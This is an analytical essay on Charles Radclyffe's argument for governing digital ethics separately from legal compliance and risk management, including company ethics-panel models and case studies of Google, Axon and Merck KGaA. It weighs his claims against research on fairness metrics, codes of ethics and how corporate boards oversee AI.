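# Charles Radclyffe on digital ethics as a part of corporate governance

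## What does Radclyffe mean by digital ethics, and how does it differ from law and risk management?

Digital ethics concerns how people and organisations ought to use computers, data and software. It grew out of computer ethics, an academic field that developed in the 1980s to study privacy, computer crime, software ownership and delegating human judgement to machines. From the mid-2010s, public attention moved to the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), and many companies published lists of AI principles. Charles Radclyffe, a British technology entrepreneur, thinks that instead of starting with a list of principles, a firm should manage the ethics of all its digital technology as a governance activity, alongside legal compliance and risk management but separate from them.

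Radclyffe studied law at Cambridge but went into business, according to a speaker profile, London Tech Week's *Charles Radclyffe*. He launched the US operations of BIPB, a data analytics firm, in 2010 and later became its chief executive. He then held senior posts at banks, including head of emerging technology at Deutsche Bank Labs in London in 2016 and 2017. He was head of AI at the investment firm Fidelity International from October 2018 to February 2020, according to a company directory, The Org's *Charles Radclyffe*. He then co-founded EthicsGrade, an agency that rates companies on how well they govern technology. Its ratings are a type of ESG rating, which covers environmental, social and governance matters that a balance sheet leaves out.

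His main texts on the subject, with some earlier traces of it, are these:

- a podcast interview of January 2018, Byford's *17. Narratives in tech ethics with Charles Radclyffe*, which ranges over dubious business models and the law of automated cars;
- the white paper *Ethical by Design* (January 2020), written with Richard Nodell, which holds the central argument;
- an undated article that followed it, techUK's *Comparing your Digital Ethics ratings to your competitors*, published by the British technology industry's trade body;
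- interviews with the business site TechRound, apparently in 2021, with a risk-management magazine in BRINK News' *AI Is an ESG Issue*, before 2023, and with a think tank in Grady's *5 Q's with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade* (March 2023);
- a journal paper of March 2023 with two co-authors, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham's *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which reviews a European self-assessment questionnaire.

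### Why act before the law requires it

Radclyffe traces his interest in digital ethics to the analytics firm. He told TechRound that his clients were excited about the commercial prospects and his engineers about the puzzle, but that some of the work seemed to him to cross a "creepy line". Many clients were large financial brands, and he worried that their reputations would suffer if their customers ever understood how the firm gathered and used data. This was around 2011, when criticism of Facebook or Google was unfashionable.

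By the time of the white paper, the public backlash against technology companies had a name, "techlash", which became popular around 2018. That year the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. In his BRINK News interview, Radclyffe called the scandal the "hole in the ozone layer" moment, when ordinary people suddenly noticed the darker side of the technology, though they did not yet behave any differently.

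Radclyffe and Nodell compare the technology industry to two others that governments regulated too late to prevent damage. Factories polluted air and water long before governments limited what they could discharge, and banks built up the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis before regulators restrained them. Radclyffe and Nodell argue that digital firms should work out their own limits while the damage is still small.

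In their 2023 paper, Radclyffe and colleagues roughly measure how far law can lag behind technology. The internet cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor, was invented in 1994, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force about 24 years later, in May 2018. At that speed, they estimate, enforceable AI regulation would arrive in the mid-2030s. The EU's AI Act entered into force much sooner, in August 2024. Radclyffe had partly expected this, having told TechRound that regulators were now working to a shorter timetable.

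The historical comparisons make a stronger case for early limits than for corporate ethics. Binding rules did most to reduce industrial pollution, and a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, saved the ozone layer. Someone could accept all the points about pollution and banking and conclude that society needs faster legislation. Radclyffe does not oppose that conclusion. In Tech Wire Asia's *Tech could be the great leveler* (2017), he predicted that markets left to themselves, together with technology, would take us "to a very perverse place", and the 2023 paper puts an obligation on industry to join the public debate about regulation.

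His case for something beyond law rests on a claim about why people stop trusting a company. In the techUK article he concedes that many firms have lost data or broken privacy rules, but he holds that consumers withdraw trust because they half-consciously ask whether the product is meant to serve their best interests and decide that it isn't. The article gives no survey or other data for this. Cambridge Analytica, the best-known scandal of the period, also fits the claim imperfectly because it involved law-breaking as well as creepiness. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over it, and the US Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty of 2019 came out of the same affair. It is hard to tell how much of the backlash was due to the law-breaking and how much to the creepiness.

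### Ethics as something people do together

The white paper defines ethics as an intentional and intersubjective activity. "Intentional" means that people do it on purpose, so a firm that avoids harm only by luck is not practising ethics in this sense. "Intersubjective" means that it exists between people, who can discover it only by talking to each other.

Radclyffe and Nodell separate ethics in this sense from law, morality and taste. One way to tell them apart is by how someone would settle a question. A lawyer can look up whether a firm may keep a customer's location data for five years. A person can settle a moral question by consulting their conscience, or a question of taste by consulting their likes and dislikes. But no one at the firm can work out alone the ethical question of whether customers would feel betrayed to learn that it keeps the data. Someone has to ask the customers,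 and asking may change what they think.

This definition is stipulated, and not all philosophers would recognise it. They often use "ethics" and "morality" interchangeably, or call ethics the study of morality. The closest philosophical idea is probably the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. But Habermas was asking what makes a norm right, while Radclyffe and Nodell want to give companies practical guidance, and a stipulated definition can serve that purpose.

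Elsewhere Radclyffe uses the word "ethics" more loosely. In Innovations of the World's *Charles Radclyffe* (2021), he lists worries about smartphones that consume attention, decisions delegated to machines, privacy, exploitation and lost jobs, and calls this whole "field of worry" ethics. In the techUK article, the task is to manage the best interests of stakeholders, meaning everyone a firm's activity affects. He spoke to BRINK News about how well a firm aligns itself with its stakeholders' values. Interests and values can differ, since people sometimes value what is bad for them. Switching between them causes trouble when a firm has to decide whether a popular product is unethical.

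### Three domains, three ways of settling a question

The practical core of the white paper is a division of governance into three domains, each with its own method.

Compliance is a matter for experts, because whether a practice is lawful depends on statutes, regulations and court judgments. A firm finds out by asking people who know them, and customers' opinions have no bearing on the answer.

Risk and safety is the domain of standards and process. Engineers specify what a system should do, test whether it does, and fix it where it fails. Radclyffe includes many issues here that others treat as ethics. A conference abstract from his time at Fidelity, CX Network's *Charles Radclyffe*, lists explainability, transparency and bias among the risk and safety issues and says that AI ethics needs separate treatment. The reason, according to his later techUK article, is that best practice on bias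 and discrimination already exists and is growing, and that the first line of defence is tight engineering. He adds that engineers dominate the technology industry and feel most comfortable in this domain, which is why firms easily mistake it for the whole subject.

Ethics deals with questions that call for structured conversation with the people the technology affects, because experts cannot look up the answers or find them by testing.

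Software that screens CVs shows how risk management and ethics raise different questions about the same product. Suppose a firm wants a program to read job applications and reject the weaker ones. "How do we stop it discriminating?" is a risk question, even though it sounds moral, because it concerns how to make the program work properly and assumes the firm will use it. "When is it acceptable to use it at all?" is an ethical question. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental screening tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Even if the engineers had repaired it completely, the ethical question would have remained. Applicants might accept an automated sift of ten thousand forms for a graduate scheme but resent the same program deciding promotions in an office of thirty. They might want to know that a machine had read their application,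 or want a person to look again. Testing the software for bias would not tell the firm whether people held these views.

The white paper's other main example is whether a chatbot should have a gender. Radclyffe and Nodell argue that two firms can each consult the people concerned and reach opposite answers without either necessarily being mistaken, because their customers and staff differ. Radclyffe gave Grady a similar example from Fidelity's offices in different countries. On an early visit to China, he admired how smoothly facial recognition and QR codes were used to sign up new customers, but he knew his German colleagues would react very differently to the same proposal.

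Regulation can end such a disagreement. If a legislature banned gendered chatbots, both firms would have to obey, and a question for discussion would become one for lawyers. Similarly, New York City now requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, so CV screening, which Radclyffe assigns to engineering, has also become a compliance matter there. The three domains therefore sort questions by how a firm can settle them at a given time and place, and the same topic may fall into more than one.

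### Why the subject is wider than AI

None of this depends on machine learning, and the white paper deliberately includes cases without any. One concerns a fire alarm with male and female voices, where listeners may infer something from which voice gives the orders and which gives the reassurance. Another concerns emails that arrive late at night. Email is lawful and works as designed, and a manager who writes at eleven in the evening may mean nothing by it, but the employee who reads the message in bed may feel obliged to answer. The relation between them has changed, and an intersubjective definition locates ethics in that relation.

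The wide scope is also practical. Radclyffe and colleagues observe that many firms that advertise their AI are really installing robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules to do clerical work. An ethics programme for AI alone would miss most of what such a firm does, or the people running it would spend their meetings arguing about which systems qualify. Radclyffe told BRINK News that the definition of AI hardly matters, since a responsible organisation should want good controls whether it uses AI, quantum computing, Excel or paper.

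Like Radclyffe, techUK held in a 2019 report that digital ethics must not centre on AI alone, according to ITPro's *techUK urges companies to integrate digital ethics into business decision-making*. Keeping to that wider scope has proved difficult. techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2025), on the trade body's ninth annual Digital Ethics Summit, opened its review of the year with rapid AI adoption, the maturing of AI assurance and a shift in debate from AI safety to security. The interviews also describe EthicsGrade as an agency focused on AI governance. Clients and journalists ask about AI, and a rating firm has to meet that demand.

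### The maximalist definition

The 2023 paper restates the separation more strongly. Radclyffe and colleagues call for a "maximalist definition of ethics" that covers everything people would count as good or bad about a technology's effects. Citing Lewis Mumford, the American historian and critic of technology, they ask whether people fully foresaw and desired a system's consequences, which is a broader question than whether the system works as intended.

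They begin by arguing that lay people hear "ethical" as the broadest word for what is good. If a company calls a product ethical but means only that it is legal and free of bias, the public will think the company has assured them of much more than it has.

Their example is a content bubble on a social network, where the platform keeps showing people more of what they already look at. Even if the platform complies with an adequate law and its engineers have removed discrimination and other statistical faults, it may still make money in ways that harm its users' mental health, well-being or relationships. Such a product is ethical in the narrow sense but may be unethical in the maximalist sense. The example is well chosen because an ethical objection remains after compliance and engineering have both succeeded.

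Radclyffe also claims support from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which stated in its 2019 guidelines that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. He and his colleagues read these requirements as three domains of governance, each needing its own management, and match them to compliance, ethics and safety.

The expert group's scheme matches Radclyffe's in outline but less closely in content. The 2023 paper cites Radclyffe and Nodell's white paper when it explains that being ethical requires engaging with stakeholders and giving them ways to provide feedback. The expert group instead defined "ethical" as adhering to ethical principles, including fairness and explicability. Radclyffe assigns discrimination and explainability to risk and safety. The group therefore agreed with him that law and sound engineering are not enough, but it included in the ethical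 pillar some matters that he excludes.

### Is bias only a technical matter?

The expert group left fairness where it was because engineers need a measure of bias before they can remove it, and the common measures conflict with one another.

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply through the CV screener. In the first group 50 would do the job well and in the second 20 would, perhaps only because the firm advertised where qualified members of the first group tend to look. The program recommends 80 per cent of the suitable people in each group, and 80 per cent of those it recommends in each group are suitable, so by those two measures it treats the groups identically. It recommends 50 people from the first group, of whom 40 are suitable, and 20 from the second, of whom 16 are suitable. But 10 of the 50 unsuitable applicants in the first group get through, or 20 per cent, compared with 4 of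 the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent.

Better programming will not remove the gap. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *v* the share of recommendations that are sound, and *m* the share of suitable people whom the program misses. The share of unsuitable people who get through is then

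*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *p* differs between the groups and the program lets any unsuitable people through, then *v*, *m* and the final share cannot all be equal across the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016. An engineer can usually equalise two of the three quantities by letting the third differ. Choosing which one to give up is a value judgement about whose disappointment counts for more: that of the suitable person whom the program rejects, the unsuitable person who had less chance of being let through by mistake, or the employer who relies on the recommendation. Deciding what doing the job well means, and therefore who is "suitable", is also a value judgement.

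Radclyffe and Nodell can reply that a firm loses nothing important by classifying bias as a risk. In their scheme, engineers do the work on bias, and the firm oversees it as a matter of ethics by discussing with stakeholders whether bias has received enough attention.

The reply answers the worry that teams neglect bias, but it does less to answer the objection that measures of fairness conflict. A team could take bias seriously, spend a year on it, and still have chosen the measure without consulting anyone else. Radclyffe comes close to admitting this difficulty in his BRINK News interview, where he says that people are poor at explaining whether they have achieved fairness and tend to twist the definitions when they work from principles. If so, fairness cannot be a specification that engineers are given and then meet.

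A small fix seems possible, and it suits Radclyffe's own method. The firm would use the structured conversation to choose a measure of fairness, and its engineers would then test and correct the program against that measure. The CV screener would then raise at least two ethical questions, whether to use it and what should count as fair treatment by it. A firm that left "bias" entirely to its engineering department would be wrongly leaving the second question to engineers.

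### Neutral on outcomes

Radclyffe and Nodell describe ethics as holding the conversation well, without favouring any particular answer. Radclyffe also told Grady that "there's no right answer", and that the only things that can be measured objectively are how well a company understands its stakeholders, takes up their objectives and acts on them. He joked that EthicsGrade would have succeeded when both the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*, which have very different readers, used the same engine to rank companies for their audiences.

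Yet the whole case for digital ethics rests on the promise of better outcomes. The white paper presents it as a way to spare the public from limits that again come too late, and the techUK article presents it as a way to reduce expensive mistakes and techlash. If no answer is right, it is not obvious why these outcomes are better, except that they benefit the firm.

John Rawls distinguished pure from imperfect procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a correct result apart from the procedure, so whoever wins a fair lottery was entitled to win. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a separate standard, and the procedure may fail to meet it, as when a properly conducted trial convicts an innocent person. The gendered chatbot looks like a case of pure procedural justice. If both firms consulted honestly, there may be nothing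 else either could have got wrong.

The content bubble looks like the second. Its users might well say that they enjoy what they see. Radclyffe and colleagues still count it as a possible wrong because of what it does to health and relationships, which is a standard from outside the conversation. They soften the point by saying that people might agree the outcome was negative if they analysed it fully. But nobody has held that fuller discussion, so the company has to guess how it would end, relying on its own view of what is good for people. Radclyffe's texts pass over the difference between stakeholders' values and their best interests, but it matters here because a firm that follows users' values will keep the bubble for as long as they like it, while one that follows their interests may have to overrule them.

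Radclyffe could probably keep a narrower form of neutrality. A firm can avoid ranking the reasonable preferences of Chinese and German customers, or of two newspapers' readers, and still hold that some harms count against a product whatever the outcome of consultation. The comparison with industrial pollution already depends on this kind of judgment, because it makes sense only if the damage was bad.

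## Who in a company should be responsible for digital ethics?

A company needs people to hold the conversations that Radclyffe and Nodell call ethics and to act on the results. Their white paper describes four ways to organise this work, based on two choices. The first is how widely to spread engagement, from a small panel of experts to the whole firm. The second is how closely to tie ethics to strategy, meaning the decisions about what the firm will build, buy and fund.

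| Who takes part | Ethics loosely tied to strategy | Ethics closely tied to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts | Ethics Board | Ethics Council |
| The whole firm | Ethics Champions | Ethics Network |

### How the four models work

Suppose the personnel department of a large firm wants to buy a program that screens CVs. An Ethics Board would probably never see the proposal, because it sets principles at a distance from the firm's operations. It might have said years earlier that a person should review any decision that seriously affects someone's life, and left the department to work out whether rejecting a job application counts. This distance makes the board more independent but less informed. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, expect outside boards to feel less pressure from a company's internal incentives, but to take longer to get information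 and to understand how the company works.

An Ethics Council also consists of experts, but it reviews projects before the firm funds them. The personnel department would have to explain its plan while it was still cheap to change or drop. But a council sees only what people submit, and a project can change after it is funded. Schuett and colleagues also warn that if an ethics panel helps to assess risks, other teams may rely on it and assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

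Ethics Champions work inside the company's teams, either as volunteers with other jobs or as embedded specialists. A champion in the personnel department could object to the CV program in the meeting where someone first suggests it. *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, by the responsible-business consultancy BSR, gives two examples: Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs, who train their teams to notice and raise ethical problems, and an Ethical AI Debate Club at the clothing company H&M. The argument for champions is that engineers, product teams and sales staff make many of the decisions that matter, and no panel will hear about most of them. But champions can only persuade, so if the head of recruitment has a target to meet and the champion is a junior analyst, the firm will probably buy the program.

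An Ethics Network spreads responsibility through the business units and backs it with formal controls, as banks did with compliance after the 2008 crisis. The personnel department, for example, might have its own ethics officer, who would have to approve a purchase. The obvious drawbacks are expense and paperwork. Banks also had regulators pushing them. Since 2016, for example, Britain has held named senior managers personally accountable for their part of a bank. A technology firm that copies the structure has no regulator to make people take it seriously. Radclyffe and Nodell admit that few examples of the Network existed when they wrote.

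Companies can mix the models. Microsoft has both champions and a committee of about 20 people, called Aether, that advises its leadership on AI.

Radclyffe and Nodell say they have no preference among the four options, but their argument tends to favour the Network. A panel of experts that hands down principles fits badly with their view of ethics as dialogue. Large firms also run compliance and risk management through formal controls in their business units, and volunteers can't give ethics the same standing. Wade and Yokoi (2022), of the business school IMD, also partly favour wide engagement, and suggest that an ethics panel's most important job could be preparing the business to function without it.

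In a 2021 interview, the Georgian Impact Podcast's *Data and Digital Ethics in ESG*, Radclyffe contrasts ESG with corporate social responsibility (CSR), which he describes as charity runs and local good works that employees start themselves, with no strategy behind them. Ethics Champions could easily become the same if no one senior listens to them.

### What he asks of the board of directors

In the same interview, Radclyffe puts the board of directors at the top of the structure. ESG starts when the directors pull a "strategic lever". This affects all the organisation's work, and reports come back up so that the directors can manage it. He compares a company to a three-legged stool, whose legs are financial return, risk management and the company's wider impact, and thinks the great companies of this century will be those that balance the three.

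He also wants accountability for digital ethics to be part of the governance structure, like accountability for preventing bribery, and he wants the board of directors to receive reports from a public ethics forum. As Schuett and colleagues point out, many directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, so they need an independent source such as this forum.

The bribery comparison is less convincing. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Directors therefore have a strong reason to ask who runs the procedures and whether they work. They have no comparable legal reason to ask about a lawful product that makes customers feel spied on. Bribery is also easier to oversee, because everyone agrees that a company should pay no bribes.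 A report on digital ethics will often describe a disagreement, and directors will have to judge whether managers handled it well.

### How many boards of directors have taken this on

Many boards of directors have recently taken on part of this responsibility, at least for AI. Niemann (2025), of the accounting firm EY, found that 48 per cent of Fortune 100 companies cited AI as part of the board's oversight of risk in 2025, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. About 40 per cent had made at least one committee responsible for AI, up from 11 per cent. The figures come from the filings of 80 companies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights (2025).

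Wenger (2026) found a similar level among the S&P 100 in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a study for the shareholder advisory firm Glass Lewis. In 2025, 54 per cent of these companies told shareholders that the board or one of its committees oversaw AI. Of those, 63 per cent, or about a third of the S&P 100, used a committee. Only 28 per cent of the S&P 100 disclosed both this oversight and an AI policy. These figures count disclosures and don't measure how much time directors spend on AI.

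The audit committee most often oversees AI, and does so at 21 per cent of the companies in EY's sample. Radclyffe would probably object, because audit committees deal mainly with accounts and controls, and he wants ethics kept apart from risk. Niemann gives him some support, finding that companies described AI oversight more fully when a committee other than audit had the job, and that the duties they listed sometimes included the responsible and ethical use of AI.

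The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divides the work in a way that partly resembles Radclyffe's scheme. Wenger reports that its full board of directors keeps overall responsibility, while the audit committee discusses AI in finance and another committee covers classified programmes. The governance committee oversees a sustainability plan, which includes a goal of training AI developers in engineering approaches to ethical principles. This makes a separate committee responsible for ethics, but training developers does not involve talking to the people the technology affects.

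Few directors know much about AI. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives figures from the Conference Board, a business research group. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025, but the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025. Niemann's much higher figure of 44 per cent is the share of companies that mention AI anywhere in describing their directors' qualifications. The shortage may last. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 27 per cent called specialised expertise, in AI or cybersecurity for example, very important when choosing a new colleague, while 81 per cent said the same of fitting in with the board's culture.

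Responsibility is also unsettled among executives. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports a survey of 514 heads of information security. Between 15 and 19 per cent, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Where one was, it was most often the head of security at companies with revenue under $1 billion, the chief information officer at those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a head of AI at larger ones. All three are technology posts, so Radclyffe's complaint that engineers mistake risk and safety for the whole of digital ethics still seems relevant, although the survey covered AI governance, not ethics.

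### Google, Axon and Merck

Three well-known ethics panels give a rough test of whether the white paper's two axes pick out what matters.

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI, which was to meet four times a year. Bryson, one of the members, explains in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that they were going to spend their whole first meeting testing a facial recognition policy Google had drafted internally. Google had looked for people who would criticise it forcefully but could also listen and change their minds. The council never met. Johnson and Lichfield (2019) recount in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that Google closed it after little more than a week. Nearly 2,500 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on gay and transgender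 people, immigration and the environment.

The engagement axis explains the council's failure fairly well. Google picked a few outsiders to think about ethics for the company, but its employees had strong views of their own and voiced them without being asked. More power over management wouldn't have saved the council, because it never gave any advice for managers to ignore. A veto might even have made the fight over its membership worse.

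Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, is harder to place on the axes. In 2018 it set up a panel of outside experts to advise on AI in policing. The panel had only two formal meetings a year, but Axon showed it products still in development, so it worked much like an Ethics Council. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the panel influenced Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

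In May 2022 the panel considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for situations where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun, and voted 8 to 4 against it. Soon afterwards a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The panel had never evaluated that use, as the members who resigned wrote in a later report for the Policing Project.

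Nine of the twelve members resigned. They had always known that they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time, they said, it had bypassed its commitment to consult them at all. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the panel, told The Markup (2023) that Axon's operating principles required the consultation and that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without it. Axon then halted the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. The resignations seem to have stopped the project when the vote had not, but panel members can resign only once, and by September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

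Using a different one of Radclyffe's four models might not have changed much at Axon. The panel was already involved enough in strategy to vote on a weapon before its first trial. Champions or network officers would have worked for the same chief executive who made the announcement. Only the board of directors could have overruled him, so Radclyffe's demands on directors seem more relevant here than the choice of model.

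Merck KGaA, a German science company separate from the American drug maker Merck & Co., began work on digital ethics when it entered a cancer-research venture, Syntropy, with the data analytics firm Palantir. Its Executive Board appoints a panel of outside experts, whose advice is not binding. But Wade and Yokoi report that the company's rules require leaders who reject the advice to explain their decision in writing. Jean-Enno Charton, then Merck's director of digital ethics, told Tech Monitor that a business leader who ignored the panel would have a "very hard time justifying" it. The panel works from a code of digital ethics that Merck's board of directors approved, which makes rejecting its advice even harder to defend.

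The results so far are small. In *The Principle-at-Risk Analysis (PaRA)*, Nemat, Becker and colleagues (2023) report that the panel advised Syntropy to check its partners' standards of patient consent and to engage with patients. Syntropy began drafting procedures for vetting partners, and a patient representative joined the panel's sessions on medical matters. According to Merck KGaA's *Digital Ethics (Entity Specific)*, the panel discussed the recording of virtual meetings in 2025, and the company then introduced automatic deletion of recordings after four weeks. Both accounts come wholly or partly from Merck's own staff. Neither describes the panel opposing a product that the company badly wanted, as Axon's panel did, so they don't show whether the duty to explain would hold in such a case.

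Merck has also been moving from a panel towards a Network. A central office takes questions from the business units and prepares cases for the panel. Since January 2024, the life science business has put every new project through a semi-automated check that scores its ethical risks. Complex cases go to the panel. Merck extended the check to personnel and digital health projects in 2025 and wants to use it throughout the company.

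This is a good example of the model that Radclyffe and Nodell had trouble finding, but it shows how formal controls can change the activity they are supposed to support. Staff can run the check with no prior knowledge of ethics. In Radclyffe's terms, scoring a project is closer to risk management, and the ethical conversation happens only for projects that go beyond scoring. Charton had told Tech Monitor that making ethical review a compulsory part of development would "lose people", but one of Merck's three main businesses now comes close to making it compulsory.

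### The power to bind management

Axon and Merck both let advisers see real projects, and both kept the right not to follow their advice. Axon was supposed to hear from its advisers before it acted, but faced no formal penalty for failing to do so. Merck has to reply to its advisers in writing. Meta's Oversight Board has more power, because it can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding powers.

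Power is better treated as a third variable, separate from Radclyffe and Nodell's strategy axis. They could argue that the axis already covers power, since a council that reviews projects before funding has some control over the money, and a network with formal controls may be able to withhold approval. But the axis would then measure both how close the ethical discussion is to a decision and whether it can stop that decision. Axon's panel was close to decisions about products but couldn't stop them. Meta's Oversight Board can reverse decisions about content, but its binding power doesn't extend to what Meta builds.

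Meta has given an advisory board made up largely of outsiders a veto over a narrow class of decisions, so Wade and Yokoi are too sweeping when they claim that no business can do this. Schuett and colleagues write that a company can sign a contract with a legally separate ethics board and agree to follow its decisions. The board still can't force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. An internal panel is weaker, since senior managers or the board of directors can disband it. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards would probably be more effective, but expect many companies to refuse them.

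That judgement is based more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results. Nemat and colleagues noted in the same year that researchers had systematically analysed the work of only a few digital ethics panels, including Meta's and Microsoft's.

One option that Schuett and colleagues mention would connect an ethics panel to the board of directors, which Radclyffe wants to be accountable. The contract could let the directors override the panel, but only with the same voting majority as the panel's. Axon's directors would then have needed a two-thirds vote to go ahead with the trial that the panel rejected by 8 to 4. To cover the school drones, the contract would also have had to require Axon to bring the plan to the panel.

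## What should a firm do instead of publishing principles?

Radclyffe looks for "protocols", meaning procedures that govern what a firm does, and for evidence that the firm follows them. Many firms have instead given whoever is responsible for digital ethics a list of principles, which he thinks is the wrong tool to apply to a new project. On the Georgian Impact Podcast, he said the AI principles that Samsung and HSBC had recently published were marketing. He pictured senior people in a room with post-it notes, agreeing on the "six or seven least offensive words". He said such statements have some value, but very little for anyone trying to find out whether the company carries a risk.

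Radclyffe told BRINK News that firms usually drift into "ethics-washing", the appearance of ethical concern without the substance, when they write a single code of conduct. He also said that when a firm writes rules for everyone, and for its engineers in particular, the engineers don't quite get it right and the firm is embarrassed in the press. Both problems arise because the codes are vague. Words like "justice" and "balance" rule out almost nothing, so they offend nobody and engineers can't build from them.

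*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites scholars who similarly warn that a company can offer an ethics statement in place of real accountability. Radclyffe still sees one use for published values. He told TechRound that EthicsGrade would print companies' ratings beside their stated values so that readers could judge each company by its own criteria, which they could not do for a firm that published none.

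### Do codes change what people do?

The most direct test used a code written for the whole computing profession. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the rest that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, mostly based on real questions from an online programming forum, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

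The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to meet legal emissions limits only when they detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't have it.

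The participants only reported what they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. The control group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier experiments in other fields, six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code and two that found no significant effect. The experiment supports the complaint that a general code may add little to an employer's bare assurance that ethics matters, but it would be too strong to conclude that codes are useless. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites the experiment in an argument close to Radclyffe's, for moving software teams from codes of conduct to ethical deliberation.

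Research inside companies gives his complaint more support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI commercially, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 100 of the studies found that the available guidance was too abstract to apply to real projects. One was a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives, whose organisations were still struggling to apply guidelines published by large technology companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff find difficult than of what would help.

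The same review also contains some evidence against Radclyffe. Recent studies describe firms that have moved from voluntary guidelines to compulsory checklists and internal audits, and teams that have rewritten general checklists to suit their own work. These practices come close to the protocols he asks for, and some firms seem to have developed them by starting with the general statements he dislikes.

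### From stakeholders to a published decision

Radclyffe's alternative follows from his view of ethics as dialogue, and he borrows its steps from ESG practice. A firm identifies its stakeholders, finds out what each group cares about most, and looks for conflicts between those concerns. It then decides how to handle each conflict and publishes the decision with its reasons. On the podcast, he described working through the groups in turn: employees, customers, prospective customers, the market and investors. He said the biggest risks lie in issues that several groups care about, presumably because mishandling one would anger all of them at once.

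His fullest example, in the BRINK News interview, is about facial recognition. A multinational wants to replace the swipe cards at its offices with a camera that recognises employees and lets them through the barrier. As in his Fidelity example, Radclyffe expects Chinese staff to accept this and German staff to object. The firm works out whom the system would affect, listens to their concerns, and may decide not to use it, explaining why. When it later considers facial recognition to secure the perimeter of its factories, it may decide that security matters more than privacy and go ahead, again explaining why.

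Engineers can then "triangulate" from these two decisions to new ones. Suppose a factory manager wants cameras in the canteen to charge lunches to people's accounts. The purpose is convenience, as it was at the office door, so the answer is probably no. A camera guarding a store of dangerous chemicals in an office building is more like the one at the factory fence, so the answer is probably yes. The engineers need to know the firm's reasons to work this out. If they knew only the two outcomes, they might conclude that the firm allows facial recognition in factories and forbids it in offices, and get both new cases wrong.

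Radclyffe's remark about China is the kind of guess his method should replace with asking people. In 2019 Guo Bing, a Chinese law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had started requiring face scans from season-ticket holders. A court ordered the park to delete his facial data.

### Five or ten cases as case law

Radclyffe thinks a firm doesn't need many such decisions. "Five or 10 well thought-out examples" would give an engineering team a kind of "case law" for governing any other use of the technology, because people are good at working out what to do in cases the examples don't cover.

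In a common-law system, a judge decides a dispute on its facts and gives reasons. A later judge asks whether a new dispute resembles the old one in the respects that mattered, and either follows the earlier decision or explains why the difference is important. A company can reason the same way, but it will usually lack opposing lawyers, an appeal court and a judge with no stake in the result. It will also have ten cases to draw on, rather than the many thousands available to the courts.

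One advantage of cases is that people can agree on them for different reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), discussing proposals to guide AI models with cases, describes how a group may settle a particular case when it can't agree on a broad principle or on what the principle means. Employees might reject the office camera as undignified, the security team because hackers might steal the face data, and the lawyers because of the GDPR. But Radclyffe also wants the firm to publish its reasons, so it has to choose among these three or publish them all. The choice matters because storing the data safely would resolve the security team's objection but not the employees'.

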